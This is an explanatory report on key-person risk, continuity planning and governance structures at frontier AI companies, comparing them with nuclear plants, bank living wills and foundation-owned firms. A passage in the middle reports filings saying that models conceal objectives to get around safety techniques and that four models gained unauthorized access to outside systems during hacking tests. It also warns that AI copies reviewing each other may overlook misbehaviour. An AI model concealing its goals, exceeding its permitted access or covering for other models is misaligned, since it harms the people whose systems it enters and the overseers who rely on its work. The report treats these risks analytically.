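AI safety has its own version of the designers' problem. When a test suggests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, someone has to judge whether the model really lacks it, performed badly because the test was faulty, or recognized the test and held back. Experienced researchers are probably better at making this judgment than at explaining how they make it.

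But AI companies have advantages that weapons laboratories lack. Most of their work already exists as code, data and written messages, and a new researcher can rerun an old test in hours. AI researchers can run experiments every day, while younger weapons designers cannot learn from explosive tests as their teachers did, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a company that loses its best expert on a two-year-old model may not have lost much.

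Secrecy weakens these advantages. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that when Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, he made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private, wrote memos on a computer with no network connection, and handed out printed copies. He may have been right to worry about dangerous information spreading, but when fewer people can read a team's work, fewer can continue it after the team leaves. AI companies now have strong reasons to guard against theft, so they are likely to face this trade-off more often.

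### What the companies tell investors

Companies that sell shares have to tell investors what could go wrong, so their investor documents are a natural place to look for key-person risk. According to CNBC, OpenAI said in a document for prospective investors in early 2026 that its success and operations "rely on Key Personnel", but it named neither Altman nor any of his colleagues. It was much more specific about suppliers. It gave Microsoft its own headline among the risks and warned that a regional conflict affecting the chipmaker TSMC could severely disrupt its supplies.

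Although investors hardly needed to be told who Altman was, a generic sentence tells them less than OpenAI knew, because his dismissal had nearly emptied the company little more than two years before. It also leaves out which functions depend on whom. An investor could learn from the document that losing Microsoft would hurt OpenAI, but not whether losing one safety researcher would leave nobody able to run an important test.

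Anthropic is more open about its dependence on particular people, partly because its structure requires it. Its prospectus names Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. It also describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The filing lists Dario Amodei's reputation among its risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, with an independent trust taking over once enough of them have left.

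The Information's reporting suggests that Anthropic depends heavily on Amodei's personal authority. According to 凤凰网's account of that reporting, one investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive, and others complained that he did not listen even to experienced figures from the technology industry. He speaks to the whole staff at length twice a month about AI, politics and war. Investors who did not get their way are not neutral, but if they are right, Amodei's willingness to ignore them protects Anthropic's safety work for as long as he wants to protect it, and a successor might not have the same freedom.

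In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026) proposes a better test than a list of names. The filing shows who can pause a model's release, and he thinks investors should ask whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. If the objections of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer count only because the current chief executive respects the current officer, the company depends on the relationship between two people, whatever its policy says.

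### Does AI research make people easier to replace?

AI now does much of the work that these companies once needed people to do. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that figure from the company's securities filing. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

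AI agents should reduce dependence on unwritten knowledge in some ways. They take instructions in writing and can leave a record of what they did. A company can run many copies of a model that has read all of a team's notes, and it won't lose them to resignations. If a researcher leaves mid-project, an agent could explain the code to a successor the same afternoon.

However, the work left to humans is disproportionately the kind that is hard to write down, such as choosing which dangers to test for and deciding whether to believe a result. If AI does the routine work, junior researchers may also get less of the practice that builds this judgement. Weapons designers developed theirs by working beside experienced colleagues on real designs. A company could end up with a few senior people who can tell when the AI's safety research is wrong, and no one trained to replace them. Nobody seems to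 have measured whether this is happening.

If anything, authority becomes more concentrated. Someone still has to approve computing power and decide whether to release a model, and a person who directs many agents controls more of the company's work than a manager of 20 people did.

AI could weaken the effect of loyalty by making a mass resignation less damaging. This would help a company continue its safety work through a crisis, but it would also give staff less power over their leaders. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could reverse a board decision because the company was worth little without them. If AI agents could do most of their work, a threat to resign would put less pressure on leaders, including a threat from safety researchers who thought a release was too dangerous.

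Replacing people with AI also makes safety work depend on the model. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Nolan quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" and introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment.

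A human researcher who quietly did bad work would damage one project, and colleagues with different habits and motives would have a fair chance of noticing. But copies of an AI model share its flaws, so if Claude tended to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour in other models, it would do so in every project it led, and a second copy checking the work might well miss it too.

People can catch such errors only if they have time to look. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that AI agents may work too fast for people to check what they do (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. It found no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight, which suggests that an AI agent can do serious damage just by being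 too persistent at its assigned task.

Commercial pressure makes companies unlikely to hold back. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up AI research so that Anthropic doesn't lose to its rivals. Claude led about a quarter of the research in August, so people still led most of it. As Claude's share grows, losing any one researcher should interrupt less of the daily work, but losing the few who can check Claude's safety research could do more harm than before.

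## What would continuity planning for safety look like?

A continuity plan sets out in advance how an organization will keep a necessary function running through a disruption. A company that depends on a few people to check its safety research, for example, can decide who will take over that work before they leave. Most organizations write such plans for fires, floods and cyberattacks, but much of the method works whatever the cause. A company with a good plan for losing its chief executive doesn't need to foresee when or why that will happen.

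### How continuity planning works

The usual reference for continuity planning is the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 22301, *Security and resilience* (2019). It defines business continuity as the ability to keep delivering products and services during a disruption, at a capacity and within time frames chosen beforehand. "Business" can mean any activity central to an organization's purpose, so an AI company could apply the standard to safety testing. ISO is reviewing a draft of the next edition.

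Planners list the organization's activities and work out how the harm from stopping each one grows over time. For each one, they then set the longest interruption the organization can tolerate and a shorter deadline for getting the activity running again at some minimum level. An AI company might decide that monitoring of its agents can stop for at most an hour, while research on aligning future models can stop for a month.

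This method suits urgent work better than slow work. A month without alignment research does no visible harm, so each interruption looks tolerable by itself. For long-horizon risks, a company should probably also limit the total time this research is interrupted each year.

Next, planners identify the people, data, equipment, money and suppliers that each activity needs. ISO requires every response team to have named members "and their alternates", all with the authority and competence to do the job. The plan must also state what activates it and how to deactivate it.

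US federal agencies have more detailed rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* requires both primary staff and their deputies to sign to accept their roles, and the agency must account for them within 12 hours of activating the plan. Lawyers help draft any delegation of authority. The State of Oklahoma's *Continuity of Operations* explains that such delegations generally take effect when normal channels of direction break down and lapse when those channels return.

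Finally, the organization rehearses its plans at set intervals and after significant changes, and fixes any problems it finds. The *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), by ISOQAR, a firm that certifies organizations against the standard, treats a plan as unreliable until people have rehearsed it. It also suggests reviewing plans after a disruption at a similar organization. By that advice, every frontier AI company should have reviewed its plans after OpenAI's board proved unprepared in November 2023.

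A contested dismissal is harder to plan for than a fire. *Continuity Operations Division*, an archived FEMA page, describes orders of succession as showing who takes over if a leader is incapacitated or otherwise unavailable. But a chief executive whom the board has just dismissed may still be available, and may tell staff that the dismissal was illegitimate. An AI company's plan therefore has to specify whose instructions staff should follow during a dispute, as well as who takes over.

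### Nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must have a minimum number of qualified people on every shift. While its reactor is running, a single-reactor plant must have two licensed senior operators and two licensed operators on site, according to the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR). A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls.

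The minimum dates from 1983 and was a response to the Three Mile Island accident. Before the accident, a plant needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The NRC's review criteria for conventional reactors also call for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, so a single-reactor plant needs about 20 licensed people to keep four on duty.

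Deputies also have to stay in practice. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, according to the eCFR. Anyone who works fewer must complete at least 40 supervised hours on shift before returning to the job. Under a similar rule, a deputy head of safety at an AI company who had never run a dangerous-capability test would not qualify to take over.

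The Covid-19 pandemic made the staffing rule harder to meet. EUCI's *NRC to grant waivers for work hour limits at nuclear units* reports that the NRC was willing to raise its limit on working hours to as many as 86 a week, but warned that it would make plants shut down if they could not staff themselves properly. The first seven plants to apply got their exemptions within three days, according to Power Magazine. The regulator kept the minimum number of staff but let them get more tired, which is itself a safety risk.

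The staffing minimum's contribution to safety is hard to isolate because the industry also changed its training, equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island. The NRC now lets applicants for a new type of licence propose their own minimum, supported by analysis. Once the NRC approves that minimum, they have to maintain it, according to eCFR. This approach would suit AI companies better than a fixed number, since nobody knows how many evaluators a frontier model needs.

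Nuclear operators also can't quietly weaken their own rules. An operator needs the NRC's approval before reducing the commitments in its quality-assurance programme, though not before improving them. A reduction counts as accepted if the NRC doesn't reply within 60 days. The NRC must also consent in writing before control of a licence passes to anyone else. Anthropic, by contrast, needed no regulator's permission to drop its promise about its own models' risks in February 2026.

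### Money that managers cannot reassign

Before a nuclear plant opens, its owner must arrange funding to close it, for example through a trust fund or a guarantee from a parent company. Kock (2026), in *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding*, reports that the funds for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and the funds for 23 closing reactors held $11.5 billion. All 117 passed the NRC's check. Owners of operating reactors report every two years, or every year when closure is near or a merger is under way, and they must correct any shortfall by the next report.

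The cost estimates are less dependable than the funds. Kock acknowledges that the required minimum is not the actual cost of closing a plant, though it covers most of that cost. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* projects that the Beaver Valley 1 reactor will have $415 million when it closes, against an estimated cost of $921 million. The NRC does not necessarily treat such a gap as a shortfall, because the fund can keep growing during decommissioning.

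Nuehring (2025), an Office of the Inspector General assessment of how the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees decommissioning, compared estimates with spending in 62 annual reports from closing plants. Costs exceeded the estimate in 49 reports, 11 of which gave no explanation. Inspectors had also found four cases, totalling $266,000, in which owners had spent closure money on something else. That is a tiny share of the total, but the NRC did little to monitor withdrawals at operating plants and rarely used spot-checks, so it may have missed other cases.

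OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such protection for its computing power. A fund like the nuclear industry's would set aside money or computing power in advance, restrict what managers could use it for, and require someone to check withdrawals. The fund would not help much if the company badly underestimated what the research needed.

### Living wills for banks

The largest US banks have to plan for their own failure. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, they submit resolution plans, or "living wills", showing how they could go bankrupt without bringing down the rest of the financial system. A plan identifies the operations that other people depend on, such as processing payments, and the subsidiaries, contracts, systems and staff behind each one. The biggest of them also have to show that cash and capital will be available where needed, and to set triggers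 for board action.

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans and can jointly reject them. A bank that doesn't fix a rejected plan may face stricter capital requirements or limits on its growth, and eventually an order to sell parts of its business. In April 2016, nearly four years after the first submissions, the regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short, and in December the regulators barred the bank from setting up new international banking units until the plan improved. Without outside reviewers who could reject them, the early plans might have seemed adequate.

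None of those eight banks has failed since, so their plans remain untested. The closest cases are not encouraging. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan in December 2022, under a separate rule, and collapsed three months later after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The US authorities protected all its depositors in an emergency decision that weekend. A week later, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged for UBS to take over the bank instead. Writing a plan can still be useful because it shows which operations depend on what, but people in a fast crisis may well not follow it.

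### Key-person clauses

Investors in private equity and venture capital funds commit money for years and often choose a fund because they trust particular managers, so their contracts commonly name those managers in a key-person clause. If a named manager dies, leaves or stops giving the fund enough time, the clause bars the fund from making new investments. The remaining managers can still look after the companies the fund already owns and can usually complete deals already agreed.

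The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors, recommends that the suspension start automatically and become permanent unless a large majority of the investors vote to lift it within 180 days. The managers cannot lift it themselves, so they have a strong reason to find a replacement the investors trust.

These contracts are mostly private, and nobody seems to publish figures on how often funds suspend investment or what happens next. Investors may accept a mediocre replacement because ending a fund early costs them money. The clause can also give the named managers bargaining power, since each can hurt the fund by leaving.

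An equivalent clause for an AI company would suspend new releases when the company lost a named safety official, but monitoring of existing models would continue. Someone other than the chief executive would have to approve the replacement, and who should do so depends on who controls the company.

### What companies and laws now provide

AI companies' safety frameworks assign responsibilities but give little guidance on vacancies. OpenAI's chief executive chooses a designee who can decide in their place. The designee could act as a deputy, but because the chief executive chose them, dismissing the chief executive would put the authority of both in doubt. Anthropic's procedure requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. If either post is empty, the company can't follow the procedure until someone fills it, and whoever makes the appointment gains influence over the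 decision.

Neither company's published framework appears to name a deputy for these posts, limit how long they can stay vacant, or suspend releases until they are filled. Committees are less vulnerable to a single departure. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can lose a member and still meet, and under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, response plans go to internal councils for approval.

The frameworks don't appear to reserve any resources either. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it and the board approve them. That procedure could prevent a hasty rewrite while both posts were empty, but not after the board had filled them with people who wanted weaker rules.

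California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the internal governance practices that put their safety frameworks into effect. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it does not require a deputy, a time limit on vacancies or a reserved safety budget, and a company can weaken its framework without the state's approval.

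New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Neither law appears to require succession plans for safety posts, although an Illinois auditor could ask about them.

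The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closest to a continuity rule. Its safety chapter requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking severe risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. But the code does not require named deputies, specify what happens when a post falls vacant, or protect those resources from later budget cuts.

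Voluntary standards can still matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo at risk, so not having one breached the duty of care. A court might likewise find it unreasonable for an AI company to have no deputy for a critical safety post, even if its rivals had none, but nobody seems to have tested that argument.

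### A worked example

Suppose a company's board removes the chief executive on a Friday, and the head of safety resigns in protest on Saturday. The company is halfway through testing whether its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it has scheduled the model's release for Thursday.

**Who may release the model?** Under a framework like OpenAI's, the interim chief executive could decide, with advice from the remaining experts but without the person who ran the safety work. The board could reverse the decision if its members were not too busy with the crisis. If the top post changed hands again, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, someone who was not at the company on Friday might be making the decision by the following Thursday.

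A continuity plan could require both the acting chief executive and a deputy head of safety who had already run safety tests to sign off on any release. Neither could appoint or dismiss the other during the crisis. The board could block a release but not order one.

Without a continuity plan, a half-finished analysis of safety tests may be on the laptop of someone who has just resigned. Under a good plan, the testing team would already have saved the raw results, the exact version of the model and a list of unresolved doubts in a store that no single executive could alter. The store would also hold the pass mark for the tests, dated before the crisis. Otherwise a new leader in a hurry could look at the early results and then decide what counted as safe.

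**What pauses by default?** The plan should stop steps that are hard to reverse and protect work that keeps people safe:

| Activity | Until both posts have qualified acting holders |
|---|---|
| Releasing the new model or widening access to it | Pauses |
| Loosening the framework or moving the pass mark | Pauses |
| The weapons test | Continues if qualified staff remain |
| Using the new model inside the company | Continues within limits set before the crisis |
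| Monitoring, security and incident response | Continues, with no cut in spending |
| Serving existing customers | Continues |

If the deputy is ready to take over on Saturday night, the pause might last only a few hours, and the company could still release the model on Thursday if it passed its test in time. But if the deputy has also resigned, the pause lasts until the company finds someone qualified. Deputies should therefore not all be close allies of the person they would replace.

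The plan also needs an emergency exception, for example to release an urgent security fix. The NRC's new licensing rules let a plant depart from its licence conditions when this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly protect them as well. A senior operator or someone with an equivalent licence must approve the departure. In an AI company, the deputy head of safety could give that approval.

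A company whose shares trade in the United States generally has to disclose its chief executive's departure within four business days. It has to do the same for a head of safety only if that person is also a director or among certain senior or highly paid executives. Neither departure is in itself a critical safety incident under California's law, so the state might learn of either from the news or social media.

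The plan could have the company's lawyers notify regulators and any outside evaluator working on the test within 24 hours. The lawyers would tell them which posts are vacant, who is filling those posts temporarily, and whether the test is continuing. The notice wouldn't need to explain why anyone left, so the lawyers could draft it long before a crisis.

### Objections

A continuity plan can become a formality, as Alyeska's 248-page oil-spill plan did. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, people in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Certification under ISO 22301 offers limited protection, because an organization chooses which of its parts and services its continuity management system covers. An AI company could conceivably certify its customer service and leave out its safety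 tests.

A better check is whether the deputies can do the work. The head of safety could take two weeks off without a phone while the deputy ran a real test from the stored records. Outsiders could also check the company's preparations. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors see governance records and computing budgets and interview staff, and that the auditors' findings expire when key assumptions stop being true. They give model releases and serious incidents as examples of events that should trigger a new review. The loss of both the chief executive and the head of safety should also trigger one.

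A board that openly rehearsed dismissing its chief executive might also look as if it meant to do so, which could provoke the conflict it was preparing for. The board could more safely rehearse for an accident that leaves both the chief executive and the head of safety unreachable, and hold the drill on the same date every year so that the timing doesn't suggest a planned dismissal. But an accident drill can't prepare people for a fight over who is in charge, or for hundreds of staff threatening to leave. The board's lawyers can work through those problems on paper, as a routine duty whoever is chief executive.

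The hardest objection to automatic pauses is that people could exploit them. A head of safety who disliked a release could stop it by resigning. A chief executive could make even a justified dismissal harder by warning the board that it would freeze the company's most valuable product. Nuclear staffing rules largely avoid this problem because a plant has to shut down only when too few qualified operators remain. An AI company could likewise require a pause only when no qualified person is left to fill the role, so one resignation wouldn't stop a release if a trained deputy stayed.

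A group of safety staff could still force a pause by resigning together. That is a drawback, but if everyone qualified to judge a dangerous model has just left, nobody at the company can responsibly approve its release.

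## Would a more stable institutional form help?

A company could avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023 by making its chief executive impossible to dismiss, but then its directors couldn't remove one who misled them about safety. Rules that protect good leaders from sudden dismissal also protect bad ones, a problem that scholars of corporate governance call entrenchment.

Commitments can become entrenched in the same way. Suppose a company's charter requires it to run a particular safety test on every model. A new chief executive could not quietly drop the test. But if models learned to recognize the test, the company would have to keep running it, though it had become useless, until whoever controls the charter agreed to a change. La Porte's idea of institutional constancy allows changes that keep to the spirit of a promise. Even a very stable company therefore needs someone to judge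 what that spirit requires, and a way to replace that person if they judge badly.

### Was Altman's removal a success or a failure of oversight?

OpenAI's founders gave control to a nonprofit so that its board could overrule the business when the mission required it. On one view, the directors who dismissed Altman were using that power as intended, and the upheaval was one of its drawbacks. Anyone who treats the episode purely as instability will rate a company more highly if its board never challenges management.

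The opposite view is that the episode showed that such oversight cannot work. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they did not control the staff, the money or the computing power, and most of them soon lost their board seats. That outcome may discourage other directors from trying something similar.

One badly prepared attempt doesn't show that a nonprofit board can never permanently remove a chief executive. A board with verified evidence, a willing successor and an explanation ready for the staff might have succeeded. But it would still have faced hundreds of people who stood to lose a lot of money. The formal right to dismiss someone gives a board little power if other people can easily make the dismissal fail.

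### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic divides power between a trust and its founders. This structure is in force because the company has completed its stock-market offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares with almost no voting power.

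Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. That duty is hard to enforce because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over it, which excludes members of the public who think the company has endangered them.

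The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the duty more than a formality. Its single Class T share lets it elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested". *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The trust has no power over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It influences safety mainly by choosing directors, who oversee the executives.

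An empty seat can undo the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026, shortly before the company filed its prospectus, the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one vacant trust seat. The charter at that time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

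A holding company that belongs to seven co-founders also has a special share, the single Class F share, which casts 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither the Class T nor the Class F share pays its holder anything. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them can control it. The company can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

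*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but a tie is possible if one abstains or if there are only six. Class A shareholders would then decide the matter. The founders would keep some influence because they also own Class A shares, about 240 million each at the time of the filing, but that influence would shrink as they give away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged.

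The Class F share lapses if the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on a draft prospectus, says that founders can lose their place by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove them. It also says that a founder's successor can count towards the minimum, so the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers.

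If each founder has an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year and none is replaced, the chance that fewer than three remain is about 11% after five years and about 54% after ten. Founder control would therefore probably outlast the period in which forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers, but might not outlast a long slowdown.

After that, the board will split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Companies once used this arrangement widely to fend off hostile takeovers, because a bidder has to win elections in at least two separate years to replace most of the board. It would also slow shareholders who had good reasons to want new directors.

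Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

| Rule | Crisis it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust elects four of seven directors | Investors try to fill the board with people who would abandon the mission | Trustees choose badly or leave seats empty |
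| Founders' share casts 50.1% of general votes | A hostile bidder or angry shareholders try to take control | The founders agree with one another and are wrong |
| Founders' share follows Class A votes in a deadlock | A split among founders paralyses shareholder votes | Investors gain the deciding vote in the middle of the split |
| Founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders | One or two remaining founders keep control indefinitely | The company loses several of its leaders at once |
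| Employees vote on limited matters | Someone tries to remove certain protections without the staff | Staff threaten to leave together |

These rules determine who may choose the directors, but none of them specifies who takes over if the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer suddenly leaves. During a crisis, a safety team mostly needs to know who can approve its budget and stop a release.

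### Would it have prevented a crisis like OpenAI's?

Suppose Anthropic's directors lost confidence in Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's did in Altman. If the trust had filled all four of its seats, its directors could outvote the other three and dismiss him. The founders could not replace those directors, because their shares carry no vote on the trust's seats. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could together overrule the trust by voting, whereas Altman's colleagues and staff had to threaten to leave OpenAI in 2023 to get their way.

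A vote would probably do less damage than a threatened mass resignation, because people could keep working while they argued. It would also make it even harder for the people responsible for oversight to remove a popular chief executive. Employees who lost the vote could still threaten to leave.

Anthropic's structure limits the influence of its investors more than that of its suppliers. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. But contracts with suppliers govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner stresses that no supplier is known to have used such rights to pressure the company. Still, Microsoft became powerful at OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat, because it owned the computers and could hire the staff.

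### Who checks the founders?

The trust is the main safeguard against entrenched founders, so its independence and expertise matter. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organization. The other three trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees have long experience of public institutions, but none is known mainly for work on AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

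That may be enough for some purposes. A former central banker is well placed to notice that executives are avoiding a question, or that a company is taking a risk because its rivals are. But a trustee who can't judge a safety argument has to rely on someone who can, and most of those people work at the company. In late October, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

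Founders also have some part in choosing the people who oversee them. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives a founder time to object but not a veto.

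Outsiders also can't check how permanent the trust is. The Class T share has no expiry date, but loops notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public and suspects that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the agreement.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. Both officials oversee charities. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a different restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26% of the shares in OpenAI Group, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

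The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them, so it kept the power that the old board had used in 2023. The attorneys general did not object to the restructuring, but they obtained several commitments in return:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require safeguards, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
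- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the safety information that it receives.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, because it can block a release itself, while a trustee who opposed a release at Anthropic would have to work through directors. OpenAI has not said who decided to slow down Astra in August 2026, so that decision does not show whether the committee uses its power.

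The foundation could hardly provide independent oversight of the company's board, because almost the same people sat on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. Requiring two separate directors helps a little, but the other directors can still outvote them.

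The agreements with the states give OpenAI's board commitments that state officials can enforce, which it could point to in a dispute. In 2023, the board had to defend its mission alone against staff and investors. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they depend largely on what the company tells them. They are better placed to stop a visible change, such as removing the safety committee, than to notice that the committee has stopped asking difficult questions.

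The restructuring may also have made another revolt more likely to succeed. OpenAI previously capped its investors' profits, but the new structure gives investors and employees ordinary shares without a cap. They now have more to lose if the foundation puts the mission first.

### Do companies built to last keep their promises?

Foundations have controlled large companies in northern Europe for more than a century. In Denmark they control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, among many others. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied such companies with colleagues since the 1990s. They found that foundations rarely sell their companies, that these companies borrow less than others, and that their managers stay longer. By one widely quoted estimate from this research, a Danish company that belongs to a foundation is about six times as likely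 as others to survive for 40 years. Its profits are roughly comparable with those of other companies, although one might expect managers without demanding owners to become lazy.

The survival figure probably overstates what the legal form achieves. An ordinary company often disappears because a competitor buys it, which is not a failure, whereas a foundation can refuse to sell. Founders are also more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a dying one. And a company can survive for 40 years while abandoning the promises it began with.

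Foundation control doesn't prevent sudden crises either. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the drug company's shares but 77% of the votes. In October 2025 it fell out with the board over how quickly to replace directors, and the chairman and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's own chairman, a former chief executive of the company, took over as the company's chairman. The foundation won because it had the votes and because competitors couldn't take Novo Nordisk's factories by hiring its staff. OpenAI's directors also had the votes in 2023, but most of what they governed depended on employees who could have left.

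An American case shows why trustees need someone to watch them. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. Many people in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, objected, the state's attorney general went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked the sale. The trust then gave up. Whether a sale would have served the charity better is debatable, but outside opposition stopped it, not the trustees' own commitment to the company. The attorney general could act because a sale is public and slow, whereas a decision to spend less on safety research is private and quick, which makes it harder for an outsider to stop.

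Founders more often keep control through dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with such structures beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those in technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

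These figures don't show that founder control improves a company. Founders with the most promising businesses can demand the most control, because investors want the shares anyway. Three years is also a short period. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed American dual-class companies for longer and found that the market tended to value them more highly than similar companies at first, but this premium faded and eventually became a discount. That pattern fits the idea that a founder's control is most useful early on and does more harm as the business changes, although other things about a company also change with age.

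Share prices are a poor measure of whether a company keeps its safety promises. Meta is a more relevant case, because Mark Zuckerberg's special shares allow him to outvote everyone else. Ya Libnan reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Some of Meta's investors warned about safety and its founder was able to ignore them, whereas people who design AI companies tend to assume that investors push for profit and founders defend safety.

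Anthropic's rule ending founder control is a useful protection, but it depends on how many founders remain, not how well they have performed. If all seven founders stayed and made the same mistake, the rule would not remove them. Requiring the trust to decide whether to renew the founders' share every five years, say, would address this more directly, but each renewal date could also become an occasion for conflict.

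### Government laboratories

Some people would take the most dangerous AI research out of companies. The US government owns most of its national laboratories but pays contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006, when a partnership including the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over. Another partnership replaced that one in 2018. Each time, most of the staff stayed and the work continued under the same owner.

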